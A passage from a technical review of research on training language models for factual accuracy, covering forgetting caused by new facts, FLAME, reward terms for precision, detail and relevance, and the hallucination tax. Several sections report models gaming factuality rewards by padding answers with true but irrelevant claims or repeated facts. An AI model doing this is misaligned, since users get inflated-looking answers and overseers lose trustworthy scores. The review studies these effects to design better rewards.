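The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with between 0% and 100% unknown facts. They trained the model on each set and tested it on other facts. In one version, they stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In the other, they continued for 50 passes, by which point the model had learned every training example.

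The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to the test score. After 50 passes, they did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

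N is the size of the training set, and the other two symbols stand for the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far. If half the facts in the set are unknown, learning them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

In a further experiment, each training set contained only one category. The results show which answers the model lost. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on the highly known ones.

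| Training facts | All, early stop | Highly known, early stop | All, 50 passes | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Training on half-known facts gave the best overall score, because it improved the model's answers to other half-known questions. APEFT, Yuan and colleagues' method, also selects half-known facts for training, but uses them in preference pairs.

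Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on answers of a few words, and noted that their advice to filter out unknown facts needs testing on long answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with three newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, accuracy on highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so the new facts caused the loss.

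### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge. They found that the damage spread to other kinds of question. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are located lowered accuracy on who founded a company. The effect on these other kinds of question was weaker, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds used in training.

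Kaplan and colleagues tested a different explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar subjects. They taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its score on real places fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by at most 4 for the codes. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar drops for both kinds, and a shortage of storage space would not explain the difference either.

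They also made names that were partly city-like and partly code. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. A simplified model of memory accounts for this order. When the model learns that a new subject has answer a, the score it assigns to any answer y for an old subject changes by

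$$\eta\;\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\;k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The k vectors are the model's internal representations of the two subjects, the u vectors represent answers, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and η is the learning rate. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random code used as the subject has little overlap with Milan, so training on it barely changes the scores for Milan.

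This is good evidence that interference causes most of the loss of known facts, at least for invented places and a single type of question. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they might behave differently from real ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

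Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss in two ways. The first suits a model that does not need the new facts. They trained only its attention layers, which move information between words, and froze the rest. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and still scored 93% on the old ones. The second, self-distillation, suits a model that does need the new facts. It penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the model's internal weights did not achieve this.

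Both methods also reduced forgetting when the model was trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Ordinary training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training the attention layers alone. The self-distilled model followed instructions slightly better than the ordinarily trained model, and the attention-only model slightly worse.

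### Guesses that copy the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that a model could never answer, whereas interference concerns facts that it used to know. They proposed that a model reduces its training error on unfamiliar examples by learning one good blind guess for all of them, and that it gives this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

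Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the more closely the model's predictions matched the spread of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training set. When the researchers relabelled unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model gave the reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

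The reward has the same effect in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a right answer +2 and a wrong one −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, because declining could never score higher than guessing. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model increasingly declined. A guess that is right with probability p scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p is above 0.6.

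For long answers, the model that predicts the reward may lack the knowledge needed to assess a claim. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5, which contain true statements outside Llama-2's knowledge. It learned to give high rewards to unfamiliar claims, true or false. They trained another on texts written by Llama-2. Most of the unfamiliar claims in those texts were false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low rewards.

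They then used each reward model to train Llama-2 by reinforcement learning. On biographies, factual precision was 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the GPT-3.5-based reward model and 64% with the Llama-based one. On plots of books and films, it was 45%, 54% and 80%. The Llama-based reward model led to at least as many true claims as ordinary fine-tuning and far fewer false ones, so the gains did not come from leaving out true content. However, FActScore was used both to label the reward models' training texts and to grade the final answers, so its errors affect the results.

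### FLAME

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages. They first train it to imitate good answers to instructions (instruction tuning), then train it on preferences between answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued in *FLAME* that both stages can lower factual precision, because answers written by people contain facts the model doesn't know, and preference training tends to reward long, detailed answers.

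In a small initial experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote biographies with a precision of 55.4% when given retrieved documents and 39.1% without them. The more accurate biographies were worse training material. A model trained to imitate them reached 35.7%, while one trained to imitate biographies written without retrieval reached 37.9%. The difference was much larger with DPO. Training on pairs that preferred a retrieval-based biography to one written without documents lowered precision to 23.5% and raised wrong claims to 34.9 per biography. Pairs made only from the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, gave a precision of 41.6% and 20.7 wrong claims per biography.

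FLAME extends this to general instructions. It first asks a model whether each instruction calls for a factual answer. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a story about a pig on the moon does not. Training then has two stages:

1. For factual instructions, the model imitates answers that the pretrained model wrote itself after seeing five worked examples. For the others, it imitates answers written by people.
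2. The model trains with DPO on two sets of pairs. One set ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction, for all instructions. The other ranks answers by their share of correct claims, for factual instructions only.

The second set leaves out pairs whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, so that training for accuracy doesn't reward unhelpful answers. The table shows results for Llama-2-70B. The win rate compares each model with the one that had ordinary training in both stages. GPT-4 Turbo judged their answers to 805 instructions from the Alpaca Eval benchmark.

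| Model | Precision on biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five worked examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary first stage | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary first and second stages | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary first stage, then accuracy pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME, first stage | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
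| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME's precision was 5.6 points higher than ordinary training's. It made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, so its F1@K would also be higher for any K. Its biographies were slightly shorter, but dropping the same number of the ordinary model's weakest claims would have raised that model's precision by only about a point. The win rate of 51.2% is a tie, since chance alone can move a result from 805 comparisons by a point or two. Precision also rose by 7.1 points on the factual instructions in Alpaca Eval and by 6.0 on questions from FAVA.

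The first stage contributed most of the gain on biographies. Precision was 46.3% when Lin and colleagues followed it with ordinary preference pairs, 4.0 points above the model trained the ordinary way in both stages. On the factual instructions in Alpaca Eval, the accuracy pairs contributed about twice as much as the first stage. Accuracy pairs alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to only 40.8%, while ordinary pairs raised it to 50.0%. This supports using both sets of pairs.

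The claim counts also suggest that ordinary training did not erase facts. Compared with the pretrained model, the ordinary first stage added 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 wrong ones per biography. The ordinary second stage added 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong. In both stages, about 30% of the added claims were correct. The model seems to have learned to keep writing after it has used up its reliable facts, the same pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Apart from the GPT-4o finding, all of these results come from Llama-2 models, which date from 2023, and from the team that designed the method. A later study reproduced five training methods, including FLAME, on one benchmark.

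### What a lower score can mean

A lower score after training has several possible explanations, each with its own test: the model may have lost the knowledge, not use knowledge it still has, answer in a style that the grader marks down, or reach the length limit before it gives the answer.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers cut short | Raise the length limit | The score recovers |
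| Changed style | Show examples of the old format, or have a person grade the answers | The score recovers |
| Knowledge withheld | Require an answer to every question | The score recovers |
| Knowledge erased | Retrain briefly on some old questions and test on others | The score stays low |

The five-point loss on mathematics that Gu and colleagues report could have any of the four causes. The easiest test is to count the answers that stop at the length limit, which takes no new training. This test matters most for mathematics, where a model may write a long calculation before giving a result.

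A change in style can lower a model's score. For example, a grader that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because it appears inside a full sentence. In long answers, counting correct and wrong claims, as was done for FLAME, shows whether a model makes fewer correct claims or only more wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the resulting, more cautious model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its correct answers therefore made up 36.3% of all test questions, compared with 43.0% for the model trained with ordinary labels. This means that at least 6.7% of the questions were answered correctly only by the ordinary model. If the cautious model would get most of these right when forced to answer, it still has the knowledge and is withholding it.

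Some correct forced answers are lucky guesses, so the original model should also be tested this way for comparison. A study of all-or-nothing factuality rewards used forced answers this way. For a biography, the equivalent is asking the model directly about a fact it left out.

If none of this restores the score, brief retraining can show whether the model still has the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. The researchers retrained the model on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half. If the facts in the two halves are unrelated, retraining on one cannot teach the other, so any recovery on the tested half must come from knowledge the model still had. They concluded that the model had kept its knowledge and lost only the ability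 to apply it to the task, which they call spurious forgetting.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt can also bring back lost abilities, and that accuracy at a single point in training therefore can't show whether knowledge was erased or only hidden. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt or longer retraining might have worked.

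In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment, the model always gave a short answer in a fixed format, so withholding, style and length are unlikely to explain the loss. The remaining explanations are that the knowledge was erased or that the model failed to recall it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may only block recall, in which case some of the lost facts would still be in the model.

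There seems to be little research on forgetting in factuality training, even from 2026. Kaplan and colleagues trained models to learn new facts rather than to make a larger share of their claims true. Evidence on factuality training comes mostly from secondary tests like those of Gu and colleagues, which measure a loss of ability but don't identify its cause.

### Training on the model's own answers

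FLAME and the better reward model from Kang and colleagues both rely on text that the language model wrote itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more general reason why this might protect earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, either by imitating supplied answers or by GRPO with a reward for correct results and no KL penalty. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task.

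The models trained with GRPO kept almost all of their earlier scores on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The models trained by imitation lost more of their earlier performance the better they became at the new task, with the largest drop in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

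$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is a prompt from the new task and y is an answer drawn from the starting model. This is a KL divergence, but the usual KL penalty averages over the new model's answers instead. Measuring D requires no data from the old tasks, so a developer can track it during training.

Repeatedly training language models to completion takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues examined the link most closely in a small image network. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. D explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the version used in the KL penalty explained 93%. The size of the changes to the network's weights explained only 34% to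 58%. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that limiting changes in outputs protected old facts, while limiting changes in weights did not. In the language models, D explained 71% of the variation, a lower figure that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier measurements.

Learning from its own answers keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time, correctly in wording B 1% of the time, and incorrectly otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes both correct wordings more likely. If it keeps their ratio, the model ends up using A about 97% of the time. Each correct wording is then about 3.2 times as probable as before, and the KL divergence from the original model, which the usual penalty measures, is ln 3.2, or about 1.2. If the model instead learns to imitate a textbook that always uses B, that wording becomes 100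 times as probable and the divergence is about 4.6, although accuracy is the same.

Two further experiments support this explanation over one that credits reinforcement learning itself. In the image network, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's own predictions. On the chemistry questions, they compared four training methods. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on both correct and wrong answers from outside the model caused about as much as imitation. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the training included wrong ones.

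Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger divergence damages old abilities, and they tested only small and medium-sized models. Their new tasks also had clear measures of success, which writing a biography lacks. FactTune and FLAME fall between the methods that Shenfeld and colleagues compared, because they use DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers that the model wrote earlier. The results make it plausible that FactTune and FLAME cause less forgetting than training a model to imitate outside text, but the study did not measure this.

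*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a more direct protection, mixing data from the original training into the new training, greatly reduced forgetting. If the developer no longer has that data, a model can generate approximate substitutes.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's test scores but make it less likely to decline a question it cannot answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information, and on factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

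All four models declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three declined at most 1% afterwards. This happened because the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", and every training problem had a solution. Declining therefore never earned more than answering, as with the first of Kang and colleagues' two rewards.

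This doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' results. None of their six tests was designed to check whether a model declines unanswerable questions, so a model could keep its scores on all of them and still lose this ability. Together, the findings suggest that learning from its own answers helps a model keep its earlier abilities, but that the reward determines when it admits ignorance.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems and 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% of each after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell by at most 2 points on four tests of solvable mathematics and by 8 points on a fifth. The smallest model still declined only 4% of the word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable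 training problems to improve much.

A language model made the new problems by altering solvable ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% did not qualify as unanswerable, so some of the training may have rewarded models for declining problems they could have solved.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. Their evidence is incomplete because all of their answerable test questions were mathematical. The factual questions were all unanswerable, so a model that declined every one would get a perfect score on the factual test.

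## Rewarding precision, detail and relevance in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they are good, so it can exploit gaps in a claim checker that a fixed set of preference pairs might never expose. Chen and colleagues designed a reward to close some of these gaps, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the effect of leaving out parts of the reward.

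### A reward with three terms

After teaching the model to imitate its own most precise answers, the researchers trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt. The model had to write out its reasoning and then a final answer. A response that broke this format earned −1. Any other response earned

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+S)+\mu w$$

S is the number of supported claims in the final answer, and T is the total number of claims in it. The value of w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms.

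The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. This term discourages false claims, but a model can reach high precision by stating very little.

The second term counters this by rewarding supported claims. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less reward than the one before. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds 0.61λ, while going from 40 to 45 adds 0.12λ.

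A model can still raise both of these terms with true statements that don't answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no specific details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

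The third term penalizes such answers. The original Llama model acts as the judge. It writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two. Its prompt includes instructions to ignore length and not to check facts. With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds about as much reward as turning four unsupported claims into supported ones in a 40-claim answer. However, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer, so an answer that responds well to the question and then drifts off topic can still earn the full 0.1.

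### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained the main model with μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so its reward had no separate term for detail. They tested it on LongFact, FAVA, biographies, the factual instructions from Alpaca Eval, and two sets of difficult prompts, FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard. They used VeriScore to check the claims and GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's.

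| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The 23% is based on an average of 23.5 supported claims for the original model, but that model's published figures for the six benchmarks average 24.1, so the increase may be 20%.

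DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the DPO model. DPO's preference pairs ranked answers by precision alone, so the two methods were also trained toward different goals. When the researchers ran GRPO with only the first term of the reward, its win rate was 43.5%. About 11 points of the 16.6-point gap between DPO and GRPO with the full reward therefore come from the relevance term, and the other 6 from the change of method.

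In one published example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave a false founding year and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model avoided these errors and added the hospital's address. But it gave both the address and the founding year twice, and such repetition can raise S without telling the reader anything more. It also included general remarks about the hospital adapting to the city's needs.

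### What each term contributes

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
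| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Adding the detail term to the precision term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, even though longer answers usually contain a larger share of errors. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so they improve both factual measures. This model would have looked like the best of the five if judged only on precision and the number of supported claims.

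The detail term probably does not account for the whole change. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds only about 0.002 to the reward when supported claims rise from 30.0 to 38.3. The first term, calculated from the average claim counts, differs by about 0.04 between the same two models. The detail term may have pushed the model towards broader answers early in training, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance. The published table gives one result per setting, without error margins.

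The relevance term has a clearer effect. Adding it to the precision term raised the win rate by 11 points, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. When detail had a large weight, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

The model trained on all three terms with λ = 0.01 made 45.6 claims per answer on average, the same as the original model, but its precision was 22 points higher. The gain therefore didn't come from making fewer claims, although the model may have made easier ones.

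Rewarding only completeness causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Models trained only to cover the rubric wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content, and won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model on one medical benchmark and 22.1% on another. When the researchers also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rates rose to 68.0% and 74.1%, and the answers covered a similar amount of the rubric.

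### The length bonus in the first term

The 1 in the denominator was there to avoid division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. If P is an answer's precision, S equals PT, and the first term becomes

$$\frac{S}{T+1}=P\cdot\frac{T}{T+1}=P-\frac{P}{T+1}$$

The amount subtracted from P shrinks as the number of claims grows. At 70% precision, the term is 0.58 for an answer with 5 claims, 0.64 for one with 10 and 0.68 for one with 40. A five-claim answer would need 82% precision to match the 40-claim answer, and an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5. Adding claims raises the term whenever the supported share of the new claims exceeds the current S/(T + 1), which is always a little below the answer's precision.

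This bonus may help explain why supported claims rose even when λ was 0. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a later replication that calls the method FactGRPO, also notes this preference for more claims. But the bonus is small at the answer lengths these models produce. At 70% precision, doubling an answer from 40 to 80 claims adds less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a difference this small has little effect on training.

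DPO also raised the number of supported claims, from 17.5 after imitation to 25.7, without any such bonus. The 1 in the denominator therefore probably serves mainly to discourage very short answers. Much of the increase could have come from replacing false claims with true ones, which raises S at any length.

### Length matching in preference pairs

Preference pairs ranked by plain S/T need a different protection, because the more precise answer is often the shorter one and DPO can learn to prefer short answers in general. Chen and colleagues therefore accepted a pair only if it met two conditions:

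$$\frac{S_w}{T_w}-\frac{S_l}{T_l}>0.1,\qquad \left|1-\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\right|\le 0.1$$

The subscripts w and l mark the better and worse answers, and ℓ is an answer's length. The first condition requires a clear difference in precision. Under the second, if the worse answer has 400 words, the better one must have between 360 and 440. The researchers took ten answers to each prompt and chose the pair that met both conditions and had the largest difference in precision. They dropped prompts with no such pair, which left 3,700 pairs.

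Matching lengths also favors detail. If two 400-word answers each make 40 claims, with 28 supported in one and 20 in the other, the more precise answer also contains eight more supported claims. This fits the rise in supported claims under DPO. But matching lengths doesn't keep an answer on topic or stop a model from filling it with safe generalities, which may explain why the DPO model's win rate was so low.

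### Whether other abilities suffered

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that training did not reduce overall helpfulness. The average win rate of 54.4% is above 50% mainly because of two benchmarks, LongFact (65.2%) and biographies (59.8%). Win rates on the other four ranged from 47.1% to 52.8%, close enough to 50% to count as ties. LongFact also resembles the training data, because the language model that wrote the training prompts was given LongFact questions as examples.

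All six benchmarks consist of requests for factual information. The results support the claim that answers to such requests stayed about as helpful or became more helpful. Neither the benchmarks nor the paper's appendices test whether the model became worse at mathematics, coding or short questions. In the replication, which used a tenth of the published training, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions.

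Automatic judges made all of these measurements, and no human checked the results. In training, the original Llama model judged relevance and Llama-3.3-70B checked the claims. In the final tests, GPT-4o judged relevance and VeriScore's own fine-tuned models checked the claims. Using different judges makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one judge's quirks. But both claim checkers follow the VeriScore procedure, so a true but useless statement would probably pass both.

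The gain may also depend on the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* compared its own method with a baseline that used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward on different training questions. With this baseline, Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3-14B gained less than 2 points, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each lost less than 1. The researchers had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but the baseline worked well on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Chen and colleagues had used.

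### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Instead of counting every true claim, a reward can give credit for particular facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, prepared a checklist for each training question from facts that the model could already state:

1. The starting model answers the question eight times.
2. A second model splits these answers into claims, and a third checks the claims against Wikipedia.
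3. The researchers keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant facts. For Qwen2.5-14B, this left about 11 facts per question.

During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the facts that the answer states correctly (N₁), contradicts (N₂) or omits (N₃). The factual part of the reward is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2+N_3}+\frac14\cdot\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2}+\frac12\,\bar s$$

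The first fraction measures coverage of the checklist, and the second measures accuracy on the checklist facts that the answer mentions. If an answer states six of 11 facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four, the fractions are 0.55 and 0.86. The last part, s̄, is the average truthfulness score of all the claims in the answer. The scores come from a copy of the starting model that the researchers trained to distinguish claims supported by Wikipedia from claims refuted by it. It judged 83% of test claims correctly. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalize long answers and formatting errors.

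Facts about immigration law would get no credit under a checklist about Leon Wildes, but they could still raise s̄, because it covers all claims. Calculating the rewards was also faster, taking 127 seconds per training step compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward, because nothing had to be looked up during training. Preparing the checklists and the supporting models took about 20 hours beforehand.

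Li and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5, and the table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The score for biographies is the FActScore. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 61.1% → 65.0% | – | – |
| LongWiki (K = 32) | 54.8% → 58.0% | 54.8% → 70.8% | – |
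| LongFact (K = 64) | 78.8% → 80.8% | 41.2% → 68.6% | 97.6% |
| Factory-Hard (K = 64) | 38.8% → 39.8% | 19.3% → 29.0% | 67.1% |

Most of the improvement was in recall, while precision rose by only 1 to 4 points. The training questions included some from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and others modeled on LongFact and LongWiki, so Biographies and Factory-Hard are better tests of transfer. Scores on both improved modestly, but both still require long factual answers. The study did not test mathematics, coding or short questions.

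When the researchers trained the pretrained version of the same model on the truthfulness score alone, its precision on LongFact rose from 68.5% to 79.3%, but it won only 36.8% of comparisons there and 15.3% on Factory-Hard. Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding accuracy alone makes a judge less likely to prefer the model's answers.

Rewarding detail had opposite effects on win rate in the two studies. Li and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with FActScore as the main reward, and it won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised this to 70.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues' detail term lowered the win rate. Different judging criteria may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues' judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, while Chen and colleagues' judge assessed how well answers followed the instructions.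 The reasoning model also started with about 26 supported claims per LongFact answer, compared with 37 for the original Llama, so it had more to gain from adding detail.

### Training on short and long answers together

A developer who wants to improve a model's long answers without losing its other abilities can also train it on tasks that use those abilities. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models on a mixture of trivia, mathematics, questions about a supplied text, and open questions with no supplied text. A quarter of the mathematics problems had no solution.

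On short questions, the model scored 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining to answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. A long answer scored 1 only if every claim was supported, and it lost points for formatting errors and for giving little information. The table shows results for a version in which the model also summarized its reasoning and the checker examined the summary. AIME is a mathematics competition, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of short factual questions.

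| Test | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct | 49.2% → 65.0% | 62.5% → 62.5% |
| AIME 2025, correct | 39.2% → 52.5% | 50.0% → 47.5% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 1.9% → 2.2% | 2.7% → 1.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1% → 14.2% | 70.6% → 13.0% |
| LongFact, precision | 84.7% → 91.2% | 89.9% → 97.3% |
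| LongFact, claims per answer | 23.3 → 15.9 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

The training included mathematics and trivia, so these scores don't show how training on long answers alone would affect performance on either. They do show that a model can become more accurate in long answers while maintaining or improving its mathematics. On SimpleQA, which was not in the training mixture, both models gave far fewer wrong answers but hardly any more correct ones, so they had mainly learned to decline to answer.

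In a second version, the reward ignored the reasoning. MiMo's mathematics still improved, but Qwen3's accuracy fell by about 7 points on each year's AIME, or roughly two problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their training data was of lower quality than Qwen3's original training data and that this caused some catastrophic forgetting.

The long answers also lost correct content. The number of supported claims per LongFact answer (precision multiplied by the number of claims) fell from about 20 to 14 for both models. The trained models declined to answer 20% to 30% of the biography prompts.

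Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives to their penalty for uninformative answers, both similar to parts of Chen and colleagues' reward. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the starting model's hardly raised the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three versions. Their main reward may have made detail harder to encourage, because even a long answer lost the whole point for accuracy if it contained one false claim.

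Whether the model declined to answer also depended on the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions.

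## All-or-nothing rewards in two studies with different results

A reward can also pass or fail a long answer as a whole, as in the mixed training on short and long answers. Two other studies focus on this all-or-nothing reward. In one, the models made far fewer errors and kept their other abilities. In the other, the models left out more of the content the questions called for and got worse at creative writing. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B, so a different starting model can't explain the different results.

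### Binary RAR

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) introduced the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. They used GRPO to train two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out the conversations that contained checkable facts. The reward works in two steps:

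1. Before training, a Google search collects up to ten web pages for each request. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the request and the new answer.
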